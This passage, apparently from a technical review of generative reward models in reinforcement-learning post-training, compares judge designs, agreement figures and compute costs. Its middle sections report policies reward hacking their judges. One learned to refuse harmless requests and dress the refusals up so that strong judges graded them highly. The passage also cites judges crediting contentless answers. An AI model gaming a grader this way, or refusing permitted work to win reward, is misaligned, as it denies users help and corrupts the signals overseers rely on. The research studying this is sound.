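Both versions raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by about 3 to 5 points over the probability reward. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. With the smaller judge, a method that made as many judge calls but averaged the probabilities scored only 30.1, and one that used majority votes scored 32.8.

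The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on having a generative judge. A scalar model's scores also rank the eight answers, so a developer could use them to give each one a reward of 0.1 for every other answer it beats. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and they report nothing on the policies' sycophancy or overconfidence. The language models that judge AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench may share the training judge's biases.

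### When the checker has the same weakness

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked their policies with a stronger "gold" judge instead of human annotators, as Gao and colleagues did. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades. Some of these smaller judges graded immediately, and others reasoned first. None had a reward head, so the experiment tests the effect of reasoning, not of the head.

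The researchers first trained the reasoning judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, then trained them with reinforcement learning. They used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Nearly all the policies eventually got close to the maximum grade from the judge that trained them. GPT-OSS-120B's grades depended on the kind of judge. In this table, an agreement of 100 would mean identical grades:

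| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Outcome according to GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 85.9 | high grades |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation stage | 89.3 | high grades |

Agreement on a fixed test set predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policies trained on its reward still ended in reward hacking. Two of the reasoning judges had almost identical agreement but opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either.

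These grades made reasoning look more successful than it was. They had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so the researchers read the answers to find out why. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests and add text that made the refusals look correct, and it did so consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B gave these useless answers high grades, even after the researchers had rewritten its instructions several times to rule out the trick.

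The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's answers with another model's on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard. This small policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen policies scored much lower there, so the starting model also matters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective, particularly when they can learn from the gold judge's reasoning, but a less favourable reading fits the results equally well. A policy trained on a judge without reasoning exploits faults that GPT-OSS-120B doesn't have, so GPT-OSS-120B detects the hacking. A judge that has learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning may have the same faults as GPT-OSS-120B, and a policy that exploits them will get high grades from both judges. Some of the slow early improvement may have been genuine, but the final grades aren't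 enough to show that.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found a simpler failure, in which generative judges can give credit to answers with no real content. In the paper's tests, retraining a judge on data that included such answers, labelled as wrong, greatly reduced this failure.

### What a generated reward costs

A scalar reward model processes all the tokens of the prompt and answer in parallel, in a single forward pass. A generative judge does the same and then needs another pass for each token it writes. Liu and colleagues' best judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average. At that length, grading eight answers to one prompt takes about 7,900 tokens of reasoning, and comparing all 28 pairs would take about 27,500.

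In their experiments, training took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge. With a pairwise judge on the same hardware, it took roughly six times as long.

Shorter reasoning saves money but makes the judge's reward worse. When Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter judge on brief reasoning, it wrote an average of 43 tokens. Its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 89.3 to 79.9, and the policies trained on its reward showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with a judge that wrote about 200 tokens.

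Wang and colleagues report a smaller difference in training time. With their 8-billion-parameter judges, training took 8.2 hours with the scalar reward and 10.5 hours with the generative judge's probabilities. It took 13.2 hours with ranking within the group and 10.6 hours with comparison against anchors. Using the majority verdict from eight judgments of each pair raised the time to 15.2 hours for ranking and 11.8 hours for anchors.

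The low figure for anchors is surprising, because comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight answers with each other takes 28. By the researchers' formula, anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as answers. Writing the anchors before training may save some time, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

A developer could also use the extra computation to run a larger scalar model, or to combine the scores of several scalar models, which Aouad and colleagues list among the known ways to limit overoptimisation. None of these experiments gave the two designs equal computation, so they don't show which would produce the better policy if both used the same amount.
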